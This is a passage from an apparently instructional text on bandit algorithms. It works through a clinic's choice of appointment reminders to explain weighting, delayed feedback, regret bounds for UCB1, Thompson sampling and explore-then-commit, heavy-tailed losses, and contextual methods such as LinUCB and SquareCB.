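The model of the outcomes can be wrong too. The Beta updates assume constant attendance rates, so they give old outcomes as much weight as new ones. In simulations with drifting rates, Russo and colleagues found that ordinary Thompson sampling became less effective over time, while a version that gradually discounts old data still performed reasonably well. Designers have less theory to guide them when the model is wrong than when it is correctly specified. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the behaviour of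 Thompson sampling under a wrong model as poorly understood.

### What the analyst inherits

None of these rules reintroduces the confounding in last year's records, but they produce different assignment probabilities. For patient 21, epsilon-greedy gives B a probability of 0.05 and Thompson sampling gives it 0.229. UCB1 is deterministic except when indices tie, so it gives B a probability of 1 and A a probability of 0.

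With inverse probability weighting, a patient who gets B under Thompson sampling counts as 1/0.229, or about 4.4 patients. Under epsilon-greedy, the same patient counts as 20. Under UCB1, every patient with this history gets B, so B's weight is 1 and there are no outcomes with A to weight. Under the greedy rule, every such patient gets A, so there are no outcomes with B. If attendance rates are constant, the records still contain information about both reminders, but the analyst needs methods that don't rely on weighting.

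Explore-then-commit assigns each reminder with probability one half during the first phase, then gives every later patient the winning reminder, so the later assignment probabilities are not useful for estimating the effect. The first phase is an ordinary randomised experiment whose size the clinic fixed in advance, so an analyst can use standard methods on those patients alone. Because this analysis excludes later patients, the standard error of the estimated effect stays at about 0.031 with 1,000 patients in the first phase, however many patients get the winning reminder later.

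Thompson sampling always gives each action a positive probability, but some probabilities can become tiny. With the larger record of 200 patients, one patient who got B would count as more than 100 patients, so that patient's outcome could greatly change the estimate. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ never produces a weight above 20 because it never stops exploring, though this exploration also reduces attendances.

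A clinic's Thompson sampling software only has to draw two rates and compare them, so it may never calculate the probability of 0.229. The clinic should record that probability for each patient, or at least the Beta parameters from which an analyst can calculate it.

### Delayed outcomes and batches

So far the clinic has known each outcome before choosing the next reminder. In practice it may send reminders to 250 patients in a week and learn who attended only when the week ends. If it starts a week with the 20-patient record, the greedy rule sends A to all 250, while UCB1, calculated from the outcomes already seen, sends B to all 250. On average, epsilon-greedy sends B to 12 or 13 patients and Thompson sampling sends it to about 57.

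UCB1's choice happens to be right here. But if B's true rate were 0.2, UCB1 would send the worse reminder to all 250 patients, even though two more missed appointments would have switched its choice if the results had arrived in time. Thompson sampling keeps using both reminders because it makes a new random draw for each patient.

In *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, Wu and Wager (2022) tested this difference with 20 arms, 20,000 rounds and a fixed delay of 250 rounds. Thompson sampling with no adjustment for the delay had much lower regret than a version of UCB1 adapted to delayed outcomes. The difference was small when there was no delay and widened as the delay grew. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows that rules like UCB1 still have regret guarantees when outcomes are delayed, but with an added penalty that depends on the delays.

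Wu and Wager's guarantee for Thompson sampling holds even if some outcomes never arrive, but it assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. A clinic could easily violate this assumption, for example by recording attendances immediately but waiting a week to mark an appointment as missed. Suppose A has 50 attendances in 100 completed records and B has 60 in 100. The clinic then sends A to another 100 patients, of whom 50 attend. Until staff enter the 50 missed appointments, A has 100 attendances in 150 records, a rate of 0.67, and appears better than B. Wu and Wager found that Thompson sampling can have large regret in some settings where the delay depends on the outcome. The clinic can avoid the problem by waiting the same length of time before using any patient's outcome, whether or not the patient attended.

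Updating in batches imposes such a wait by design. The clinic calculates the assignment probabilities, uses them for the whole batch, and updates them when all the outcomes are known. No patient's attendance can affect another reminder in the same batch, so each batch is a conventional randomised experiment if the rule is randomised.

Batching slows learning, most obviously at the start. With uniform priors and no outcomes, Thompson sampling splits the first 250 patients about equally. *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) proves that long-run performance is nevertheless the same as with immediate outcomes, provided that batch sizes grow more slowly than exponentially. Equal weekly batches satisfy this condition, but batches that keep doubling do not. The result holds in the limit of very long runs, so a clinic with 40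 weekly batches should still simulate its plan. Explore-then-commit needs outcomes least often, only once before it commits.

The table compares the rules, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for epsilon-greedy and uniform priors for Thompson sampling.

| Rule | Needed in advance | Chance that patient 21 gets B | Typical failure | Probabilities usable for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 0 | Locks onto an unlucky start | None |
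| Explore-then-commit | Number of patients | 0.5 if still exploring, otherwise 0 | Commits to the wrong arm after too little exploration | During exploration only |
| Epsilon-greedy | $\varepsilon$ | 0.05 | Explores for ever | Always, and never below 0.05 |
| UCB1 | Range of rewards | 1 | Repeats one arm while outcomes are delayed | None |
| Thompson sampling | Prior and outcome model | 0.23 | Neglects a good arm because of a poor prior | Always, but some may be tiny |

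## Calculating how much a rule can lose

Before it sends any reminders, the clinic wants to know how many attendances each rule could lose. A simulation can answer this for only one pair of attendance rates at a time, but a proof can cover every pair. Such proofs usually start by counting how often the rule uses each arm.

### Regret as a count of uses

To extend the two-arm formula for cumulative regret, $R_T$, to any number of arms, let $\mu^*$ be the best arm's mean reward, $\Delta_i$ the gap of arm $i$, and $N_i(T)$ the number of times the rule uses arm $i$ in $T$ rounds. If the attendance rates are constant and nothing confounds the choice, a patient who gets arm $i$ attends with probability $\mu_i$, whatever happened earlier. Each such patient adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret, so grouping the patients by arm gives

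$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E[\mu^* - \mu_{W_t}] = \sum_i \Delta_i\, E[N_i(T)].$$

Suppose a rule sends reminder A to 400 patients on average and reminder C, whose attendance rate is 0.2, to 50. The regret is 0.1 × 400 + 0.4 × 50 = 60 attendances. With only A and B, bounding the expected number of patients who get A also bounds the regret.

### Explore-then-commit

Suppose the exploration phase assigns $m$ patients to each reminder. Reminder A certainly gets $m$ patients, and it gets the remaining $T - 2m$ only if it is ahead when exploration ends.

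Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this. For $n$ independent outcomes, each within a range of width 1, the total misses its expected value in a given direction by $a$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2a^2/n}$. The exploration has $2m$ outcomes, and we expect B's total to exceed A's by $m\Delta$. For A to catch up, the difference must fall short by at least $m\Delta$, which has probability at most $e^{-m\Delta^2}$. Therefore

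$$R_T \le \Delta\left[m + (T - 2m)\,e^{-m\Delta^2}\right].$$

Longer exploration increases the first term and reduces the second. The bound is smallest near $m = \ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta^2$, which is 461 patients per reminder when the gap is 0.1 and there are 10,000 patients. Exploration then loses 46 attendances, and the risk of committing to the wrong reminder adds at most 9, for a bound of 55.

The true expected loss is about 47, because A finishes ahead about 0.1% of the time, while Hoeffding's inequality only bounds this probability at 1%. If we use a normal approximation for the probability instead, the best exploration phase is shorter, about 275 patients per reminder, and the expected loss is about 36.

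These calculations use the gap, which the clinic doesn't know. If the gap were 0.4, the clinic would lose 184 attendances by exploring with 461 patients per reminder, while the formula would give only about 46 patients per reminder. The clinic could instead choose $m$ from $T$ alone, and setting it near $T^{2/3}$ keeps the regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$ for any gap, but $T^{2/3}$ grows much faster than the logarithm of $T$.

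### Proving the UCB1 bound

UCB1 achieves logarithmic regret without knowing the gap. For any number of rounds and any rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that its regret is at most

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

The proof starts with the bound behind UCB1's bonus, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that an average of $n$ rewards is above the true mean by more than $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$ is at most $t^{-4}$, and the same limit applies to the probability that it is below by more than that amount.

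We can't apply this directly to the arms' current averages, because how often the rule used each arm depended on the outcomes. Instead, we suppose that two lists of outcomes, one per reminder, were drawn up before the first patient arrived. The fifth patient to get A receives the fifth outcome on A's list, whenever that happens. We then require the bounds to hold for every pair of counts the rule might have reached. At patient $t$ there are at most $t^2$ pairs, and the bounds fail for a pair if B's average is too low or A's is too high. Each of these failures has probability at most $t^{-4}$, so the total probability of failure is at most $t^2 \times 2t^{-4} = 2/t^2$.

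Now suppose that neither bound fails and the clinic still sends A. B's index is at least B's true rate of 0.6. A's average is at most 0.5 plus its bonus, so A's index is at most 0.5 plus twice its bonus. UCB1 picks the higher index, which means that

$$0.6 \le 0.5 + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_A}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n_A \le \frac{8 \ln t}{\Delta^2}.$$

Once A has had more patients than this, the clinic can send it again only if one of the bounds fails.

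The rule assigns at most $8 \ln T/\Delta^2$ patients (plus one for rounding) to A before A reaches the limit. After that, the expected number of uses of A is at most the sum of $2/t^2$ over all $t$, which is $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, however long the run. For the reminders, the total is at most about 7,373 patients, and multiplying by the gap of 0.1 gives a regret of at most about 737 attendances.

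The proof does not require full independence. Auer and colleagues point out that the two arms' outcomes may be related, and that an arm's outcomes may depend on each other as long as the expected value of the next outcome, given the earlier ones, is always the same. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the proofs for several other UCB rules have the same structure. Each requires one probability statement about the estimates, and the rest is deterministic algebra.

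### How to read the bound

The upper limit on UCB1's expected loss is 737 attendances, more than the 500 lost by an equal split, but the expected loss itself may be far below that limit. If both arm averages equalled their true rates, the two indices would be level after 10,000 patients with about 877 of them on A. This suggests a typical loss of around 88.

The guarantee is more informative about how the loss grows with the number of patients. The loss from an equal split grows in proportion to that number, while UCB1's bound grows with its logarithm. Beyond about 15,400 patients, the bound is smaller than the equal split's loss. With a million patients, an equal split loses 50,000 attendances, while UCB1 is guaranteed to lose no more than about 1,106.

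We shouldn't rank two rules by their bounds, since one may just have a tighter proof. The guarantee is also for the average over many possible runs, so the clinic's only run could go much worse. The guarantee no longer holds if attendance rates drift or outcomes arrive late.

### The Lai-Robbins lower bound

Could a cleverer rule lose much less than UCB1? In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a limit for consistent rules, meaning rules whose expected use of every worse arm grows more slowly than any power of $T$, whatever the true rates are. This condition excludes the rule of always sending B, which loses nothing here but would lose heavily if A were better. For outcomes of 0 and 1, *bandit theory part i* (2016) gives the limit as

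$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i, \mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ is the average evidence that one outcome provides against a rate of $q$ when the true rate is $p$. For the reminders, $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6)$ is 0.0204. Dividing $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.21$ by this gives 451 patients on A and a loss of 45 attendances.

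In one possible world, the rates are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. In a second, B's rate is still 0.6 but A's is slightly higher, so A is the better reminder. Outcomes with B are equally likely in both worlds, so only outcomes with A can distinguish the two worlds. If the first world is true, each patient on A multiplies the plausibility of the second, relative to the first, by about $e^{-0.0204}$ on average. After 451 such patients, the data are about 10,000 times less probable in the second world than in the first.

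Suppose a rule typically used A less than this in the first world, say $(1-\epsilon)\ln T/\mathrm{kl}$ times. The same data, and therefore the same choices, would occur in the second world with probability roughly $T^{-(1-\epsilon)}$. When they did, nearly all $T$ patients would get B, which is the worse reminder in that world. The expected number of patients on the worse reminder would be about $T \times T^{-(1-\epsilon)} = T^{\epsilon}$, so the rule would not be consistent. Fan and Glynn (2021) turn this comparison into a full proof in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*.

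When the rates are near one half, the limit is close to $\ln T/(2\Delta)$, which is 46 for the reminders. UCB1's guarantee is 16 times as large. Auer and colleagues also give a rule called UCB2, which can be tuned to bring the leading term of its guarantee arbitrarily close to $\ln T/(2\Delta)$. But another term grows without bound as the leading term approaches that value, so the closest setting isn't necessarily the best for 10,000 patients.

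### What it costs to commit

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, derived the corresponding limits for rules that must commit to one arm. They studied two arms with normally distributed rewards. With a variance of 1/4, which is close to that of the reminders, their leading terms for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 patients are:

| Kind of rule | Gap unknown | Gap known |
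|---|---|---|
| Never has to commit | 46 | 12 |
| Alternates the arms until the evidence is strong enough, then commits | 92 | 23 |
| Explores for a fixed time, then commits | No logarithmic rate | 92 |

The two-world argument explains why committing doubles the loss when the gap is unknown. A rule that never commits sends B to thousands of patients, so its estimate of B's rate is very precise, and it only has to exclude worlds where A's rate is above 0.6. A rule that must commit has sent each reminder equally often, so it also has to exclude a world where both rates are close to 0.55 and A is slightly ahead. That world is harder to exclude because each rate differs from its true value by only 0.05.

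Knowing the gap between the two rates helps because it rules out the alternatives that are hardest to distinguish from the truth. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) identifies the alternatives that remain. If the clinic knows that the rates differ by exactly 0.1 and that B's is 0.6, A can be better only if its rate is 0.7. For a rule that commits to one option, the relevant alternative is the one in which A and B swap rates.

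These figures describe very long runs and are not minimum losses at 10,000 patients. For example, the fixed-length rule's leading term in the table is 92, but its expected loss in the calculation above was about 36. Garivier and colleagues prove that this rule's regret can fall below its leading term by an amount that grows without limit. In their simulations with a gap of 0.2, a rule that committed also did well on short runs and fell behind only later.

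### Worst-case bounds

If A's attendance rate were 0.599, the Lai-Robbins expression would give a loss of about 4,400 attendances, but sending A to every patient would lose only 10. A bound that depends on the gap becomes useless when the gap is small, and the clinic doesn't know the gap in advance. A worst-case bound on regret holds for every gap.

The result already proved for UCB1 also gives a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. Arms with gaps below $\delta$ add at most $T\delta$ to the loss in total, and each of the other arms adds at most about $8 \ln T/\delta$. With $K$ arms, choosing $\delta = \sqrt{8K\ln T/T}$ makes the total from each group at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. For two reminders and 10,000 patients, the bound is largest when the gap is about 0.086, where it guarantees an expected loss of no more than about 858 attendances.

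No rule can keep its loss below the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ for every set of rates. Suppose A's rate is 0.5 and B's is either 0.49 or 0.51. Even if the clinic splits all 10,000 patients equally, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.01, which is as large as the gap. Any rule will therefore send a substantial share of patients to the worse reminder in at least one of the two cases. Each patient sent there reduces expected attendances by 0.01, so the loss is a substantial fraction of 100, which is $\sqrt{10{,}000}$. With more arms, each gets fewer patients, so larger gaps become hard to detect.

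*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for Thompson sampling, which matches the best known bound for UCB1. Garivier and colleagues remove the extra logarithm for two arms with a rule called UCB\*, which replaces $\ln t$ in the bonus with $\ln(T/n)$. An arm's bonus then shrinks faster as its own count $n$ grows, but the clinic must know $T$. The table compares how the rules' losses grow.

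| Rule | With the gap held fixed | Worst case over gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, or epsilon-greedy with constant $\varepsilon$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Explore-then-commit, length set from $T$ alone | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Explore-then-commit, length set from $T$ and the gap | $\ln T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ for two arms |
| UCB1 | $\ln T$ | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ |
| Thompson sampling | $\ln T$, with the Lai-Robbins constant for outcomes of 0 and 1 | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ |
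| UCB\* | $\ln T$, with the Lai-Robbins constant for normal rewards | $\sqrt{T}$ for two arms |

The constants still matter at practical sample sizes. In the worst case, UCB\* is guaranteed to lose no more than about $33\sqrt{T}$ when rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Attendance is a yes-or-no outcome with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the limit for the reminders is half that, or 1,650 lost attendances. This is more than the 1,000 the clinic would lose by always sending A.

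### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses by random draws, so the proof has to account for unlucky draws as well as unlucky outcomes. We can pick a threshold slightly below B's rate of 0.6. The clinic sends A only if A's draw is above the threshold or B's draw is below it.

A's draws are easier to analyze. After slightly more than $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6)$ patients on A, its distribution is so narrow that each draw has about a $1/T$ chance of exceeding the threshold. Over the rest of the run, such draws add only about one more use of A.

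Let $p$ be the probability that B's draw exceeds the threshold. Whenever A's draw is below the threshold, the clinic sends B with probability at least $p$. On average, it therefore sends A at most $1/p - 1$ times in such rounds before it sends B again. If a poor start has reduced $p$ to 0.2, this limit is four patients. Each new outcome with B tends to narrow B's distribution around 0.6, so $p$ approaches 1 and the delays shrink. The proof also needs the sum of these delays to be small enough, and *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) bounds it by a multiple of $\ln(T\epsilon^2)/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is a quarter of the gap.

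Proofs of this kind came almost eighty years after Thompson proposed the method. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gave a two-arm bound of order $\ln T/\Delta + 1/\Delta^3$. The bound establishes logarithmic growth, but for the reminders its terms are 92 and 1,000 before multiplying by any constant, so it doesn't help in planning for 10,000 patients. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that the method matches the Lai-Robbins limit for outcomes of 0 and 1.

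### Rare but very large losses

A rule with an excellent expected loss can still occasionally lose almost everything. Some rules, such as Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, reach the Lai-Robbins limit. KL-UCB resembles UCB1, but its index is the highest rate $q$ for which $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\text{arm average}, q)$ is at most $\ln t$. Fan and Glynn proved that when a rule reaches the limit, the chance of losing more than $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$ for many continuous reward distributions, including the normal. The expected loss still grows like $\ln T$, but the expected square of the loss grows almost as fast as $T$.

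Very large losses typically begin with bad luck on the best arm, which here is B. After only a few bad outcomes, the clinic can underestimate B and stop assigning patients to it, so it gets no more data to correct the estimate. The clinic keeps collecting data on A, so overestimating A for thousands of patients would require thousands of unusually good outcomes.

Under KL-UCB, if the first $n$ patients sent reminder B all miss their appointments, B's index at patient $t$ is $1 - t^{-1/n}$. This stays below A's rate of 0.5 until about patient $2^n$. After 13 missed appointments in a row, the clinic doesn't try B again until around patient 8,192, by which time it has lost over 800 attendances. The probability of 13 misses is $0.4^{13}$, or about 1 in 150,000. More generally, a delay of $x$ patients has a probability of about $x^{-1.32}$, where 1.32 is $\ln 0.4/\ln 0.5$.

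This agrees with Fan and Glynn's general result for outcomes of 0 and 1, where the tail is lighter than $1/x$ but still falls only as a power of $x$. They also simulated KL-UCB with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4 over 5,000 rounds and found a tail exponent close to the predicted 1.36. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to a much broader class of rewards. For rewards with finitely many possible values, it proves that a generalised KL-UCB has exactly the tail given by Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

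The tail becomes heavier if outcomes come in streaks that the rule was not designed for. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. With independent outcomes, the exponent is 1.34. If the best arm succeeds 85% of the time after a success and 60% of the time after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent falls to 0.76. Any exponent below 1 makes the expected loss grow as a power of $T$, so the logarithmic guarantee no longer holds.

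Extra exploration makes large losses rarer. Fan and Glynn multiply the exploration term $\ln t$ in KL-UCB by $1 + b$, which multiplies both the tail exponent and the leading term of the expected loss by the same factor. With $b = 0.5$, the leading term for the reminders rises from 45 to 68 attendances. Delaying B until patient 8,192 now takes about 20 misses in a row instead of 13, and the probability of this falls to about 1 in 90 million. Fan and Glynn also prove that any rule that makes the tail this much lighter for every set of rates must increase the leading term by at least this much.

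UCB1 already has some of this protection because its bonus is wide. Its index is the same as KL-UCB's when KL-UCB is designed for normal rewards with a variance of 1. Fan and Glynn's formula for a rule used on rewards it wasn't designed for then gives UCB1 a tail exponent of about 6.9 with the reminders. The clinic typically loses around 88 attendances with UCB1, but in return a bad start is extremely unlikely to keep it from using B for most of the run.

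A designer who wants still lighter tails has to give up consistency, because *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) proves that no consistent rule has light-tailed losses. It also proves that a rule can have light-tailed losses and still achieve the best worst-case rate. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) calculates how much expected regret a designer must accept for a given reduction in the risk of large losses, and finds that knowing the length of the run in advance can reduce that risk further.

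## Assigning actions by individual characteristics

So far the clinic has looked for one reminder to send to everybody. But it usually knows something about each patient beforehand, and it can use this context to choose. Suppose the overall attendance rates of 0.5 and 0.6 conceal this pattern:

| Patients | Share | Attendance with A | Attendance with B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
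| 40 or over | 40% | 0.425 | 0.75 | +0.325 |
| All | 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

B is better on average because it helps older patients a great deal, but A works better for the 60% of patients who are under 40. Of the clinic's 10,000 patients, 6,000 attend if it always sends B, and 6,300 attend if it sends A to patients under 40 and B to the rest. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives the similar example of a new interface that makes experienced users more productive but drives newcomers away.

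### The contextual bandit problem

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, the algorithm sees a context $x$, chooses an arm, and records the reward of that arm alone. The context can include anything known before the choice, even the reminder a clerk was inclined to send. An arm's mean reward is now a function of the context,

$$f(x, a) = E[Y(a) \mid X = x],$$

and the effect of B within a context is $f(x, B) - f(x, A)$, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect. It is still an average, not the effect on any one patient.

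Contextual regret compares the algorithm with the best rule in a class $\Pi$ that the designer picks, where each rule $\pi$ maps contexts to arms:

$$R_T = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - f(x_t, W_t)\right].$$

Always sending B has zero regret against the two rules that ignore age, but a regret of 300 against the four rules that can use it. A larger class may contain better rules, but it takes more data to search. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) state in *Bypassing the Monster* that the best achievable worst-case regret against a finite class is of order $\sqrt{KT \ln |\Pi|}$. For the four rules, this is about 167 attendances, ignoring constant factors. If the clinic recorded ten yes-or-no characteristics and allowed every possible rule, it would have 1,024 kinds of patient and $2^{1024}$ rules, and the figure would be about 3,768.

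With only about ten patients of each kind, the clinic needs a model that carries information from one kind to another. Many algorithms assume realizability, meaning that the designer's class of models includes the true $f$. As Simchi-Levi and Xu point out, the best rule derived from the class is then the best rule of all, so low regret means high reward. Without realizability, every rule in the class may be poor, so an algorithm can match the best of them and still do badly.

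### LinUCB

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB, which extends the idea of UCB1 to a linear model. Each patient has a vector $x$ of $d$ features, each arm has an unknown vector of coefficients $\theta_a$, and the model assumes that $f(x, a) = x^\top \theta_a$. The steps are:

1. For each reminder, set $V_a$ to the $d \times d$ identity matrix and $b_a$ to zero.
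2. When a patient arrives, estimate each reminder's coefficients as $\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} b_a$.
3. Calculate an index for each reminder:

$$\text{index} = x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1} x}.$$

4. Send the reminder with the highest index and record the outcome $Y$.
5. For that reminder only, add $x x^\top$ to $V_a$ and $Y x$ to $b_a$.

The estimate comes from ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero and can therefore give an estimate even with very little data. The square-root term works like UCB1's bonus and is large when few similar patients have had the reminder.

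Let $x$ be (1, 0) for patients under 40 and (1, 1) for older ones. Suppose eight younger patients received A, of whom six attended, and two older patients received A, of whom neither attended. Suppose also that five patients in each age group received B, and three in each group attended.

| Next patient | Reminder | Prediction | Square root | Index, α = 1 | Index, α = 2.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
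| Under 40 | A | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| Under 40 | B | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 40 or over | A | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| 40 or over | B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the clinic correctly sends A to younger patients and B to older ones. The formula that Li and colleagues give for 95% confidence produces a larger value, $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/2}$. This value reverses both choices, because the clinic then explores whichever reminder fewer patients of that age have had. Li and colleagues warn that the formula may be too cautious, and in practice they tuned $\alpha$ on data.

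Their formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent given the features, which need not hold when earlier outcomes influenced who got which reminder. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved a bound in 2011 that allows for this dependence, and *Nearly Dimension-Independent Sparse Linear Bandit over Small Action Spaces* (2020) restates it. For the ridge estimate above, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

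$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta_a - \theta_a)^\top V_a (\hat\theta_a - \theta_a)} \;\le\; \beta = R\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{\det(V_a)^{1/2}}{\delta}} + S.$$

Here $S$ is an upper limit on the length of $\theta_a$, and $R$ limits the size of the random errors (1/2 is enough for outcomes between 0 and 1). The coefficient vectors that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in directions where the clinic has a lot of data and long where it has little. LinUCB's index with $\alpha = \beta$ equals the highest attendance rate that any vector in the ellipsoid predicts for a patient.

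*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a short proof. It defines a quantity for each direction in the space of coefficients, which starts at 1 and grows when the random errors push the estimate in that direction. The expected next value never exceeds the current one if the features are fixed before the outcome and each error averages zero given the past. An average of these quantities over all directions has the same property, so its chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The proof still holds under adaptive assignment because the clinic chooses each reminder before it sees the outcome.

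*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) sets out the derivation of the regret bound. If the ellipsoids contain the true coefficients, the argument used for UCB1 shows that a round can lose at most twice the chosen arm's bonus, or $2\beta\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1} x}$. Each outcome shrinks this square root for similar patients, and the squares of these roots sum to order $d \ln T$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the roots sum to at most order $\sqrt{dT \ln T}$. Since $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d \ln T}$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms and for a fixed number of arms. With ten features and 10,000 patients, $d\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 attendances, so a feature should be added only if its benefit justifies the extra regret.

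### Inverse gap weighting

LinUCB needs a confidence interval for each individual context. Simchi-Levi and Xu explain that this is impossible for flexible models in general, because the usual guarantees for regression only limit the average error over contexts. SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin (2020) introduced in *Beyond UCB*, needs nothing but predictions. It turns them into assignment probabilities with a formula from Abe and Long (1999), known as inverse gap weighting. If $\hat y_a$ is the predicted reward of arm $a$ and $\hat a$ is the arm with the highest prediction, then

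$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma(\hat y_{\hat a} - \hat y_a)} \quad \text{for } a \ne \hat a,$$

and $\hat a$ gets the remaining probability. Suppose the model predicts attendance rates of 0.6 with B, 0.5 with A and 0.3 with C for a certain patient, and $\gamma$ is 20. A's probability is 1/(3 + 20 × 0.1) = 0.20, C's is 1/(3 + 20 × 0.3) = 0.11, and B gets the remaining 0.69. With $\gamma = 0$ each reminder would have a probability of one third, and with $\gamma = 200$ B's would be 0.94.

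Foster and Rakhlin prove that, summed over the run, these probabilities limit regret in terms of prediction error. For a single round the limit is

$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{2K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\, E\big[(\hat y_W - f(x, W))^2\big],$$

where the expectation on the right is over the random choice of arm $W$. Imagine that the other two predictions are right but C's true rate for this patient is 0.9. The clinic loses 0.29 attendances on average with such a patient, because it usually sends something else. But it sends C to one such patient in nine, so the expected squared error is 0.11 × 0.6² = 0.04, and the right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A big loss beyond the first term can only come from a big prediction error on arms the clinic actually uses, and the regression can learn from those outcomes.

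If the squared errors add up to $E_T$ over the run, the total regret is at most $2KT/\gamma + \gamma E_T/4$. Choosing $\gamma$ in proportion to $\sqrt{KT/E_T}$ balances the two terms and gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT E_T}$. For a linear model, suitable regression methods keep $E_T$ to order $d \ln T$, so the regret grows with $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) adds that if the regression method is the best possible for its class of models, SquareCB's worst-case regret also grows with $T$ at the best possible rate for that class.

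However, the logarithmic regret of UCB1 doesn't extend to rich classes of models. Foster and Rakhlin construct problems with two arms, no noise, a gap of more than 1/4 in every context and at most $\sqrt{2T}$ candidate models. Any algorithm has an expected regret of at least $\sqrt{T}/16$ on at least one of them.

SquareCB also needs a regression method that predicts well on whatever sequence of arms the algorithm generates. Simchi-Levi and Xu's FALCON algorithm works with ordinary least squares if the contexts come from a fixed distribution. It divides the run into epochs, refits the model at the start of each, and raises $\gamma$ roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of earlier patients. If each epoch is twice as long as the one before, a run of 10,000 patients has only 14 epochs.

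The random draw gives analysts a practical advantage over LinUCB, which is deterministic except when arms tie. Inverse gap weighting gives every arm a probability of at least $1/(K + \gamma)$ because predicted rates differ by at most 1. With three reminders and $\gamma = 20$, each patient's weight in an inverse-probability-weighted estimate would be at most 23.

### The Yahoo news experiment

The best-known early test of LinUCB used Yahoo's front page, where the arms were news articles and a click counted as a reward of 1. Instead of running the algorithms on live visitors, Li and colleagues replayed a log from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown a random sample of visitors articles drawn uniformly at random from the current pool. For each logged visit, the algorithm picked an article. If it picked the one Yahoo had shown, the researchers kept the visit and told the algorithm whether the visitor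 had clicked. Otherwise, they discarded the visit. Because Yahoo had chosen articles uniformly at random, every visit had the same chance of being kept whatever the algorithm picked, so the kept visits had the same distribution as a live run on independent visitors.

The team tuned each algorithm on one day of data and tested it on about 36 million events from a later week. They described each user by degrees of membership in five groups of users with similar tastes, plus a constant. The table gives click rates, relative to showing random articles, when the site picked the article with the highest estimate learned by the algorithm. The last column is for algorithms that could learn from only 1% of the data.

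| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ignoring the user | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB, ignoring the user | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| UCB, run separately in the five groups | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, separate coefficients for each article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some coefficients shared by all articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

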